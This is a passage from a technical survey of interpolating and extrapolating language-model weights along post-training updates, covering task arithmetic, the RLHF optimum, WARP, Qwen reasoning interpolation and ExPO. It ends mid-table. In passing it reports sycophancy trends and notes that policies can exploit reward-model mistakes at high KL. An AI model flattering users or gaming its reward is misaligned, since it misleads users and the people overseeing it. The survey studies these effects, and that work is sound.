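f(x; θ_0 + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …) = f(x; θ_0 + α_iΔ_i) for every input x of task i

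and if inputs that belong to none of the tasks get the same output as before. Each update then acts only on its own inputs, and the cross terms vanish. Curvature within each update can still be as large as it likes. For example, a network's output might be the square of one weight on pictures of cars and the cube of another weight on pictures of digits. Two updates that each change one of these weights will never interfere, but neither will have an effect proportional to its coefficient. A successful merge is therefore evidence that the updates don't interact much, and not that their effects scale with α.

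Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement by counting how often a model with two updates predicted differently from the model with only the relevant one. Disagreement was rare near the pre-trained weights and rose when both coefficients went above 1. Disentanglement also depended on pre-training. When they fine-tuned a randomly initialised ViT-B/32, it averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the updates together gave only 5.5%, compared with 5.3% without any training. How pre-training produces disentanglement was still an open question in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025).

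Later theory offers conditions under which merging should work. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that disentanglement follows if tasks rely on different internal features of the network. However, their proof assumes the tangent approximation, which did not hold for CLIP in the experiments above. They also acknowledge that real tasks often share features, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

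*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* does without the tangent assumption, at the price of analysing a transformer with only one layer on simple two-way classification tasks. It proves that adding updates works for tasks that are unrelated or aligned, meaning that learning one helps with the other. An accompanying experiment trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images, then merged pairs of them using the best coefficient for the second update:

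| Relation between the tasks | Loss of accuracy on task 1, in points | Loss of accuracy on task 2, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated: colour is a clue in only one task | 3.06 | 5.65 |
| Aligned: the same colour clue in both | 0.00 | 3.23 |
| Contradictory: the colour clue reversed | 16.70 | 33.72 |

The losses are relative to networks fine-tuned for each task separately. No choice of coefficient in the range searched could rescue the contradictory pair.

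Training stages meet these conditions less well than image tasks do. SFT, preference tuning and RL can all change how a model answers the same prompt, so their inputs overlap. Disentanglement is more plausible between, for example, an update from RLVR on mathematics and one from training on requests for medical advice. If two stages both affect sycophancy, researchers still have to build the four models and measure the interaction.

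### How the measure can create a threshold

Now suppose that the outputs do scale perfectly with α. A behaviour's rate can still look as if it has a threshold. For a behaviour with probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), and for a choice between two tokens they equal the difference between the two logits. If the log-odds run as −4 + 6α, the rates are:

| α | Log-odds | Rate of the behaviour |
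| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 99.3% |

Each half of the update adds 3 to the log-odds. In percentage points, the first half adds 25, the second adds 61, and extrapolating by another half adds only 11. The model's logits change at a constant rate throughout, but someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that the behaviour emerges in the second half of the update and then saturates.

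Scores for long answers can curve much more sharply. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all 100 of its tokens are correct, and errors are independent. If the update raises accuracy per token from 0.90 to 0.99, success on the whole answer rises from about 0.003% to 37%. Half of that improvement per token, to 0.945, raises success on the whole answer to only 0.35%, which is about 1% of the full gain.

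Flip rates also depend on the test questions, because the right answer starts with a larger lead on some than on others. Suppose a model always gives its highest-scoring answer, and an update shifts it towards the user's mistaken claim by 4α logits. If the right answer starts with a lead of 3 logits on every question, the sycophancy rate jumps from 0 to 100% at α = 0.75. If the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the same update makes the rate rise in a straight line from 0 at α = 0 to 100% at α = 1. A straight dose-response curve therefore doesn't prove that the logits change linearly with α either, since the distribution of leads could cancel out a curve in the logits' response.

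It helps to record the log-probabilities of fixed candidate answers on each prompt and plot them beside the rate. Converting the overall rate to log-odds is not a substitute, because it can understate the change on individual prompts. If half of the prompts start at log-odds of −6 and half at 0, and the update adds 6 to all of them, the overall rate goes from 25% to 75%, but its log-odds rise by only 2.2, about a third of the change on each prompt.

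### What a change in β does

For preference tuning, there is a theory of what should scale. RLHF looks for a policy (a model seen as a set of probabilities for responses) that earns a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the SFT model. It measures the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over responses y drawn from the new policy q, where p is the reference policy. For one prompt and a reward r(y), the aim is to maximise

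Σ q(y) [r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y))], with Σ q(y) = 1

A larger β means a heavier penalty for moving away. The solution takes three steps:

1. Add c(Σ q(y) − 1) to the objective, where the multiplier c enforces the constraint. Differentiate by q(y) and set the result to zero, which gives r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) − β + c = 0.
2. Solve for q(y), which gives q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) · exp(c/β − 1).
3. The last factor is the same for every response, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so it equals 1/Z, where Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β).

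The optimal policy is therefore

π_β(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives this proof and adds that the optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave. In RLVR with the same penalty and a reward of 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the ratios between the right answers' probabilities unchanged. The formula doesn't cover SFT, which has no such reward.

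Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use the formula to find the optimum for a different β without retraining. Let λ be the coefficient when outputs are mixed, so that α can keep its meaning for weights. With a penalty of β/λ instead of β, the optimum satisfies

log π_(β/λ)(y) = (1 − λ) log p(y) + λ log π_β(y) + constant

Setting λ = 0.5 corresponds to doubling the KL penalty, and λ = 2 to halving it. So if a "weaker" stage means one with a heavier penalty, its log-probabilities in theory lie on the straight line between those of the two models. The derivation treats the probability of each response as freely adjustable and doesn't involve weights, so the network that produces the λ = 0.5 policy may have weights far from the midpoint between the two models' weights.

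Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering response 20% of the time and an honest one otherwise, the reward is 0.3 higher for flattery, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then flatters 83% of the time. Doubling β lowers this to 53%, and halving it raises it to 99%. The log-odds rise by 3 for every unit of λ, so the percentage follows the same S-shaped curve as before.

Z is a sum over all possible responses, which are too many to add up for a real model. Liu and colleagues approximate the mixture one token at a time, by averaging the two models' logits with weights 1 − λ and λ. They compared the mixed models with models retrained at each penalty. When they rewarded a small model for writing summaries of a set length, the mixed and retrained versions earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths.

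In a more realistic summarisation task, another language model judged the outputs on 1,000 texts, and the results for the mixed and retrained models generally agreed, even for λ well above 1. Above 1, the results diverged on a different measure, how often a model gave the human-preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. The evidence therefore supports the approximation better for interpolation than for extrapolation.

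Training also rarely reaches the exact optimum, but interpreting the mixture doesn't require it to. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proves that, for λ between 0 and 1, mixing log-probabilities gives the policy with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the two original policies. This result holds however the two policies were trained.

### Two rewards

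The same argument works for two rewards. Let π₁ and π₂ be the optimal policies for rewards r₁ and r₂, with the same reference policy and the same β. For the combined reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, Liu and colleagues substitute each policy's log-probabilities for its reward, which gives

log π_w(y) = log p(y) + w₁ log(π₁(y)/p(y)) + w₂ log(π₂(y)/p(y)) + constant

This has the same form as the merging formula θ_0 + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂, with log-probabilities in place of weights. If w₁ and w₂ sum to 1, the reference policy cancels and the result is a weighted average of the two policies' log-probabilities.

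The log-odds between any two responses then contain no interaction between the rewards, although one can still appear in percentages. Tamine and colleagues relied on the same additivity to divide credit among sources of preference data. A policy made by merging weights is not guaranteed to match the two-reward optimum unless its logits are close to linear in the weights. Experiments on reward-specific policies test how close it comes.

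### Mixed weights against mixed outputs

Comparing the two kinds of mixture gives a direct test of nonlinearity. Let h(α) be the logits of the model at α, for a fixed prompt and fixed preceding tokens. If h(α) = h(0) + αb + α²c, the difference between mixing weights and mixing logits is

h(α) − [(1 − α)h(0) + αh(1)] = −α(1 − α)c

The slope b cancels, leaving only the curvature c. The gap is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, and between them it is largest at α = 0.5. Beyond α = 1 it changes sign and grows, reaching three times its midpoint size at α = 1.5. In the toy network, the gap is +0.5 at α = 0.5 and −1.5 at α = 1.5.

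In the tangent regime there is no gap, so any gap beyond numerical error shows that the logits are not linear along the line, however the behaviour is scored and whether or not training reached an optimum. The comparison should use differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The test needs no further training, but it should cover several values of α because higher-order terms can cancel at a single point.

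Published comparisons mostly use scores of generated text. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large separately on positive and negative film reviews. They added the positive and negative weight updates to the original model with coefficients α and −α, and separately applied the same combination to the logits instead of the weights. For α between 0 and 1, the two methods gave almost identical curves for how positive the text was and how predictable it was under a larger model. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the tangent approximation.

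Liu and colleagues made the same comparison on the line from SFT to DPO with Zephyr-7B, a chat model. Mixing weights worked, but not as well as mixing logits, which suggests some curvature along a real preference-tuning update. However, they scored the models on only 160 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, so comparing the logits directly would be stronger evidence.

Plotting both mixtures also helps explain a bend in a dose-response curve. Suppose a researcher mixes weights and finds that sycophancy stays near zero until α = 0.6, then rises steeply. If mixing logits gives the same curve, the bend probably comes from the step between logits and score. If mixing logits gives a steady rise, the bend comes from the network's nonlinear response to its weights.

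## Experiments that interpolate between the start and end of a stage

Most researchers who interpolate between the start and end of a training stage are trying to limit the damage the stage does. Preference tuning can make a model worse at things it learned earlier, which researchers call the alignment tax. To reduce it, they build models at several values of α, score each one on the stage's own goal and on older abilities, and plot one score against the other. The plot helps them choose a model, but it often omits the α values needed to draw a dose-response curve.

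### Reward gained and abilities lost

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations and then ran RLHF on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their version of RLHF samples several responses to each prompt, fine-tunes the model on the response that the reward model scores highest, and repeats. They interpolated between the models before and after RLHF, which isolates the RLHF stage from the earlier fine-tuning.

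The tests of abilities the model had before RLHF covered common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation from French. RLHF affected these abilities differently. As training went on and the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense accuracy improved at first and then fell.

Lin and colleagues compared interpolation with other ways of limiting the loss of abilities, including stopping RLHF early, penalising distance from the starting weights and training the model to keep its old outputs. Each method has a setting that trades reward for retained ability, and interpolation's best combinations of the two were better than those of nearly all the other methods. Mixing pre-training data into RLHF, in amounts up to four times the RLHF data, did worse than interpolation on two of the three kinds of benchmark.

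A frontier gives only partial information about the two underlying curves. Let R be the share of the stage's reward gain that a model at α has, and F the share of the stage's forgetting. If both equal α, the frontier is a straight line. If it bows towards high reward and low forgetting, R is larger than F along the way, which can happen for different reasons:

| | Share of reward gained, R | Share of forgetting, F | Where R = 50% and F = 25% |
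| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities are lost late | α | α² | α = 0.5 |
| Reward is gained early | √α | α | α = 0.25 |

Both rows satisfy R = √F, so they produce the same frontier. Finding out which row describes a real stage requires plotting reward and forgetting separately against α.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) made interpolation a regular step of RLHF. They trained policies from one SFT model by reinforcement learning, merged them, and then interpolated from the merged model back towards the SFT model. With Gemma 7B, they measured the reward and the KL divergence from the SFT model at α = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They treat KL as a sign of forgetting, but it counts every change in the model's outputs, including the changes that the stage was meant to produce.

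They found that lowering α reduced KL proportionally more than it reduced reward. Some of this follows from the definition of KL, which can't be negative and is zero at α = 0. Its slope there is therefore zero, and its leading term is proportional to α². Reward usually has a non-zero slope at α = 0. If these leading terms dominate, a model at α = 0.3 has 30% of the full reward gain but only 9% of the full KL. Almost any smooth update would show this pattern near the SFT model, so it is weak evidence about what RLHF in particular did.

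Comparing the interpolated models with checkpoints saved during training is more informative, because KL also starts from zero during training. Ramé and colleagues found that the interpolated models consistently had higher reward at the same KL than checkpoints from the two merged runs. Training for longer and then choosing a smaller α also gave better results at low KL. A small fraction of a long stage's update can therefore outperform a short stage, which is further reason not to treat an interpolated model as equivalent to one trained for less time.

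The WARP line isolates the RL stage, but its end point is a merge of several runs. Merging alone raised the reward, and merging up to five policies improved the frontier further, so some of the advantage over the training checkpoints may come from the merge. Ramé and colleagues also warn that their reward model tracks human preferences well only at low KL. At higher KL, a policy can earn reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so a rising reward curve near α = 1 doesn't necessarily mean better responses.

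The effect of α can also differ between parts of the network. When Lin and colleagues interpolated only the lower layers back towards the model before RLHF, both the reward and the older abilities consistently improved. RLHF had therefore changed those layers more than was best even for its own reward. Their explanation is that the old and new tasks share low-level features, and that averaging gives the model a more diverse set of them. The supporting theory uses a simplified classifier, so it applies to RLHF only by analogy. They also gave each block of layers its own coefficient, which improved the trade-off further. The resulting models are not on the straight line between the two checkpoints, however, so they don't belong on one dose-response curve.

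### Three phases between two Qwen models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed curves in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*. They interpolated between the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which usually answers directly, and the Thinking version, which writes out long reasoning first. The weight on the Thinking model runs from 0 to 1. It is called the Thinking share here, rather than α, because the Thinking model was not trained from the Instruct model.

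Wu and colleagues used the benchmarks AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). They also counted how many responses contained the marker that closes a Thinking model's reasoning section. The table shows accuracy averaged over repeated samples and length in tokens.

| Thinking share | AIME: responses with the closing marker, in % | AIME: accuracy, in % | AIME: length | IFEval: accuracy, in % | IFEval: length | GPQA: accuracy, in % | GPQA: length |
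| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 15,097 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 41.3 | 570 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 16,794 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 48.9 | 1,107 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 12,448 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 61.3 | 5,634 |
| 0.5 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 64.5 | 7,548 |
| 0.6 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 66.2 | 8,769 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 66.2 | 8,427 |
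| 1 | 99.9 | 80.4 | 22,813 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 65.8 | 9,114 |

Wu and colleagues divide the line into three phases:

- **From 0 to 0.4**, the closing marker is almost absent. The share of AIME problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts rises from 76.7% to 90.0%, while average accuracy rises more slowly.
- **From 0.4 to 0.6**, the marker goes from almost never to almost always. Average accuracy on AIME jumps by 15 points, but the share of problems solved at least once stays at 90.0%. The model becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.
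- **From 0.6 to 1**, AIME responses get much longer. Accuracy levels off at about 0.8, where the model matches the Thinking model with 23% fewer tokens.

The phases describe AIME better than the other two benchmarks. At a Thinking share of 0.4, the model has made 27% of its total accuracy gain on AIME but 82% on GPQA. Length also changes differently across benchmarks, falling and then rising on AIME but peaking at 0.4 on IFEval.

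IFEval gives the clearest example of a change that comparing only the two end models would miss. They score 83.5% and 86.6%, but the model halfway between them scores 68.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to instructions that limit the length of the answer. One of their examples suggests a further reason. When asked to pick one of three phrases, the interpolated model at 0.4 deliberates at length, like a Thinking model, but then writes a marker for calling a tool instead of the marker that closes its reasoning. A scoring program that removes only properly closed reasoning would treat the whole deliberation as the answer and mark it wrong.

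The same example casts doubt on the idea that explicit reasoning only appears in the second phase. At 0.4, the model already reasons in that response, but the response isn't counted as reasoning because the marker is wrong. The abrupt change may be in the choice of one token, and a measure can create that kind of threshold on its own. Scoring the reasoning text directly would show whether reasoning itself appears more gradually.

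Where the switch happens also depends on the model and the prompts. Wu and colleagues place the middle phase between 0.5 and 0.8 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for a pair of models based on Llama 3.1 8B. At a share of 0.55, the 30B model produced the closing marker in about a third of IFEval and GPQA responses but only 1.5% of AIME responses.

Sampling settings probably don't explain the phases. All the mixed models used the Thinking model's settings, while the Instruct model used its own, but when Wu and colleagues varied the settings for the mixed model at 0.4, its IFEval score changed by only 1.6 points. Small differences near the Thinking end are less reliable. The mixed model solved 93.3% of AIME 2025 problems at least once and the Thinking model solved 90.0%, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

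### Which layers carry the change

To find out where the reasoning behaviour comes from, Wu and colleagues took some layers of the 36-layer network from the model at a share of 0.8 and kept the rest from the Instruct model. They tested these combinations on AIME:

| Layers from the mixed model | Accuracy, in % | Length, in tokens | Responses with the closing marker, in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
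| None | 46.6 | 15,097 | 0 |
| First third | 42.5 | 32,151 | 0 |
| Middle third | 54.7 | 20,679 | 11 |
| Last third | 51.4 | 14,987 | 31 |
| First two thirds | 59.1 | 18,044 | 48 |
| Last two thirds | 69.5 | 13,159 | 100 |
| All | 80.5 | 17,574 | 100 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the Thinking model's reasoning patterns lie mainly in its middle and later layers. The layers also interact strongly. Changing the middle third alone produces the marker in 11% of responses and changing the last third alone produces it in 31%, but changing both produces it every time. Changing the first third alone lowers accuracy by 4 points, while adding it to the middle third raises accuracy by 4 points and adding it to the other two raises it by 11, so no single number describes its contribution. Even the Shapley values can't be calculated, because the first and last thirds weren't tested together.

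They also left out one type of component at a time. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Leaving the feed-forward parts as they were in the Instruct model reduced the share of responses with the closing marker from 99.95% to 0.68%. Doing the same with the attention parts left the marker in place but lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%.

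The experiment shows that the marker depends on changes to the feed-forward parts, and that accuracy depends partly on changes to attention. Wu and colleagues go further and infer that the model's ability to think in steps comes from the feed-forward parts and the knowledge it needs comes from attention. The feed-forward parts hold most of the weights, so leaving out their changes probably removes more of the total change than leaving out attention's. A fairer comparison would remove changes of equal length from each.

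### Why the Qwen line does not isolate a stage

Both Qwen models are finished products of separate post-training. If they share an ancestor θ_0, with updates Δ_I for Instruct and Δ_T for Thinking, then a mix with Thinking share s has the weights

θ_0 + (1 − s)Δ_I + sΔ_T

Moving along the line both adds the Thinking update and removes the Instruct update. The gain on AIME could come from learning long reasoning, removing the tendency to answer directly, or the interaction between the two. The fall in IFEval accuracy is ambiguous in the same way. Developers may also have used different data, objectives and numbers of stages for the two models, so even Δ_T measured separately might not be the update from a single stage.

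By Wu and colleagues' measure of weight similarity, Instruct and Thinking are closer to each other than either is to the original base model or to the earlier hybrid Qwen3-4B, which can answer in both styles. They may therefore share a good deal of training beyond the base. Similarity can't identify which stages they share, and the developers would have to release the common ancestor to settle that question.

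Wu and colleagues also replaced the Instruct model with other models, keeping 80% of the weight on the Thinking model. AIME accuracy was 81.9% with the hybrid model, close to the 80.5% with Instruct, but fell to 67.7% with the base model. All three mixes still solved 93.3% of the problems at least once. The mix with the base model is easier to interpret because it applies 80% of the difference between the base and Thinking models, but that difference combines all the stages of post-training.

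*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports that loss and accuracy change smoothly along the line between the base and post-trained weights of models trained to imitate larger ones. The shape of the loss curve depended on the test text, because base, instruct and thinking models each have lower loss on different kinds of text. The line runs from a base model to a finished one, so it doesn't isolate a single stage. To do that, researchers would need to interpolate between consecutive checkpoints of one pipeline.

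### Flat curves and merges that don't help

Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, did this for SFT. The model has 135 million parameters, and Li trained all of it on a single graphics card. Li then interpolated from the last pre-training checkpoint to the SFT checkpoint and averaged the scores on six standard benchmarks:

| α | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4141 |
| 0.25 | 0.4138 |
| 0.5 | 0.4147 |
| 0.75 | 0.4133 |
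| 0.875 | 0.4150 |
| 1 | 0.4137 |

The score changes direction at every step, but the whole range is less than 0.002. With this many questions, the sampling error of one model's mean is about 0.004. The error on differences between the models should be smaller, because they all answered the same questions, but the pattern still looks like noise. Li calls the difference too small to establish a general benefit and points out that each training stage ran only once. The best α was also chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure its advantage.

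Full SFT lowered the mean by only 0.0003, so there was hardly any drop for interpolation to reduce. Li also did not measure instruction-following, which SFT was supposed to teach, along the line. The curve therefore covers only what SFT might have damaged.

An average can also hide forgetting, since a model may lose some answers and gain as many others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore follow individual questions. They count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before a stage and wrong after it, then subtract the number of such changes that guessing would produce. On questions with four options, a model that goes from 80% to 70% accuracy would be expected to lose about 2% of the questions through luck alone:

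(0.20 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.02

Here 0.20 / 3 is the estimated share of lucky guesses before the stage, and 0.30 is the share of wrong answers after it.

They mixed three 7B models with the checkpoints that those models started from, so each interpolation covers a single kind of training. OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B were trained to reason through SFT, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had extra pre-training on code. Mixing in even a small amount of the earlier checkpoint made Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3 perform worse, severely so for OpenThinker3. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall, but lost a moderate share (roughly 10% to 20%, by their definition) of the unmixed model's knowledge.

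Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. They suggest that their checkpoints may be further apart than those in earlier merging studies, which would mean more curvature along the line between them. They also mention that earlier studies often merged eight or more models, but that can't explain why their results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who merged two.

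The two studies also had different goals. Lin and colleagues wanted the best combination of reward and old abilities, and were willing to give up some reward. Harmon and colleagues compared the mixed model with the fully trained one, question by question. A mixed model can offer a good tradeoff between reward and old abilities and still be worse than the fully trained model at everything the stage improved.

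Some of this forgetting may be a change in how the model answers, as with Pythia's old answer words. In Harmon and colleagues' samples, some coding models put the right answer inside program code, and others gave a number when the question asked for a letter. Forgetting curves need the same answer-format checks as Wu and colleagues' IFEval curve.

Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe interpolation inside a working pipeline for a small mathematics model. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, they ran a short SFT stage and averaged the result with the checkpoint from before it. They ran a second SFT stage from that average and averaged again. If both averages used equal weights, the final model was

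θ_RL + ½Δ_1 + ½Δ_2

where Δ_1 and Δ_2 are the two SFT updates. They report that SFT taught the model new skills but pulled it away from the way of sampling solutions that it had learned through RL, and that averaging balanced the two.

Their benchmark table can't confirm this. From the second RL checkpoint to the final averaged model, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 91.4% on AIME 2026 and from 32.1% to 43.4% on a set of harder problems, and fell slightly on questions from research papers. But the table doesn't include the SFT models before averaging, and the limit on response length roughly doubled between the two measurements. The gains could come from SFT, averaging or longer answers. Prignano and colleagues report no other values of α, so their results don't show how accuracy varies with α.

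They did test averaging on its own earlier in the pipeline. Three models trained further from the same base scored 73.0%, 74.6% and 71.6% on a mathematics test when prompted to reason, while the average of their weights scored 80.2%. That average contains a third of each model's update, so the result is evidence about merging parallel runs, not about applying a third of a single run's update.

### Refusal and sycophancy

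All these studies measure ability, reward or response length. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that interpolates between the OLMo or Tülu checkpoints and measures refusal, sycophancy or a similar trait. Existing studies of these traits compare the ends of stages. Blank and colleagues found a jump in sycophancy during OLMo 3's preference tuning, which would be an obvious change to study by interpolation.

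*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied the same DPO training to two models that differed in the last stretch of pre-training, which for one of them was aimed at safety. Both models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, but the safety model's refusal rates fell less, although they had not been uniformly higher at the start. This suggests that future experiments plotting refusal rates between the start and end of DPO should use several starting checkpoints.

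In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked sycophancy across 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then measured how much more often the model abandoned that verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, post-training changed the average difference by at most about 15 percentage points.

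The questions on which the model gave way under pressure changed much more. Huang and Cai tried to predict the effect of pressure on each question in the released model from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how the model answered without pressure. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, predicting from the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining error, and predicting from the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. Across the models they compared this way, predicting from the base model removed at most 15% for this kind of disagreement.

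A curve of average sycophancy between those SFT and DPO checkpoints could therefore be nearly flat even if the model gives in to the user on different questions as it moves from one to the other. Detecting that change would require a separate curve for each question.

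## Experiments that extrapolate beyond the end of a stage

Researchers extrapolate to find out whether a behaviour had finished changing when the stage ended, which interpolation doesn't show. They apply more of the stage's weight update than training did.

### What growth and breakdown show

The earlier model agrees with its users' mistakes 20% of the time after SFT and 40% after preference tuning. If the rate is 50% at α = 1.5 and the answers are still coherent, then the update contains a direction that raises sycophancy, and sycophancy could still have increased when training stopped.

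It doesn't follow that the developers stopped training too early. Once an RLHF run has converged, a small step further along the update gains nothing on balance, so the slope of the reward R equals the slope of the KL penalty βK:

∇R·Δ = β ∇K·Δ

KL is normally still rising at α = 1, because the model is still moving away from the SFT model. Reward must then be rising too, so even a fully converged run would get a higher reward just past α = 1. The KL penalty kept the run from moving that far.

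If a behaviour stops growing past α = 1, the measure may have reached its ceiling. If the output breaks down, we can't conclude anything about the behaviour. Suppose that at α = 3 half of the outputs are gibberish and 25% of all outputs are sycophantic, down from 40%. Among the readable outputs, the rate is 50%. We can't tell from either figure whether the update still promotes sycophancy, because the prompts that still produce readable outputs may be unusual.

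Most extrapolations fail eventually. When Wang and colleagues forecast later RL checkpoints, accuracy rose and then fell as they forecast further ahead. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, extrapolation between strict and loose rewards continued the trade-off until the outputs collapsed. Stability also depends on the extrapolation method. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares two methods on a driving-scenario generator. Extending the line between a realistic model and an adversarial one quickly made the generator unstable, while adding multiples of the learned preference vectors was much more stable.

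### ExPO's assumption and its twelve pairs

Zheng and colleagues start from the assumption that a preference-tuned model θ_1 lies part of the way from its SFT checkpoint θ_0 to a better-aligned model θ_2 that nobody has trained:

θ_1 = (1 − γ)θ_0 + γθ_2, with γ between 0 and 1

Solving for θ_2 gives θ_0 + (1/γ)(θ_1 − θ_0), which is the model at α = 1/γ. If preference tuning covered two thirds of the distance from θ_0 to θ_2, the better model, θ_2, is at α = 1.5.

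Their justification is a first-order expansion around θ_1. If Ω measures how well a model matches human preferences, a small extra amount of the update changes it by

Ω(θ(α)) − Ω(θ_1) ≈ (α − 1) ∇Ω(θ_1)·Δ

so the method works whenever Ω is still rising at α = 1. They consider this likely, since preference tuning should raise Ω steadily along the way. But a higher score at the end of a stage doesn't guarantee a rising slope there. In the toy network, the output is higher at α = 1 than at α = 0, yet it is already falling.

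They tested twelve open models whose SFT checkpoints were public. For each, they built models at several values of α up to 1.5 and chose the one whose answers to held-out instructions had the highest average reward-model score. None of the twelve had been trained with that reward model. They then ran AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as a judge to estimate how often a model's answer would be preferred to a reference answer, also from GPT-4. A length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The last column of the table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Each arrow goes from the score at α = 1 to the score at the chosen α.

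| Model | Preference tuning | Chosen α | Win rate, in % | Length-controlled win rate, in % | GSM8K, in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | DPO | 1.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 14.0 → 28.3 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | 1.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 | 11.4 → 27.3 |
| Starling 7B alpha | RLHF | 1.2 | 15.0 → 18.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 | 62.3 → 61.6 |
| Starling 7B beta | RLHF | 1.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 26.4 | 66.6 → 65.7 |
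| Snorkel 7B | repeated DPO | 1.3 | 24.7 → 28.8 | 24.0 → 26.4 | 36.1 → 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (Salesforce) | repeated DPO | 1.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 67.3 → 59.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | RLHF | 1.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 30.4 → 31.2 |
| InternLM2 7B | RLHF | 1.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 27.1 → 30.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | RLHF | 1.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 61.3 → 62.8 |
| Tülu 2 7B | DPO | 1.5 | 8.5 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 | 27.3 → 26.7 |
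| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 1.5 | 11.2 → 15.6 | 15.5 → 17.6 | 38.3 → 38.8 |
| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 1.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 62.6 → 59.4 |

Both win rates rose for every model. Seven of the twelve did best at 1.5, the largest value in the search, so the experiment did not show where their performance would start to decline.

GSM8K accuracy rose for six models and fell for six. The Llama 3 model lost almost 8 points, even though GPT-4 judged its responses more favorably. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, rose for all twelve. Zheng and colleagues don't report TruthfulQA scores for the SFT checkpoints (α = 0), so it isn't clear whether extrapolation continued a rise that preference tuning had begun, as the consistent gains suggest, or produced something new.

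They do give all three points for zephyr-7b-dpo, a released DPO model trained from a public Zephyr SFT checkpoint. The length-controlled win rate was 8.7% at α = 0, 17.3% at α = 1 and 20.2% at α = 1.3. The full DPO update added 8.6 points, and extrapolating by a further 0.3 added 2.9, or nearly 10 points per unit of α. Over this range, the win rate grew at about the same pace past the end of the stage as before it.

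### Preference or longer answers

Across the twelve models, the ordinary win rate rose by an average of 4.4 points and the length-controlled win rate by 2.1, so correcting for length removes about half of the apparent gain. The gap is largest for InternLM2 20B, which gained 10.1 points before the correction and 2.4 after it.

Zheng and colleagues accept that extrapolation can amplify a bias towards length along with the preferences that the stage was meant to teach. They studied this by training four models from the same Zephyr SFT checkpoint on 5 to 40% of the preference data. The last row of the table is the released model, which used all of it:

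| Share of the data | Best α | Reward at α = 1 | Reward at the best α | Length-controlled win rate at α = 1, in % | Length-controlled win rate at the best α, in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
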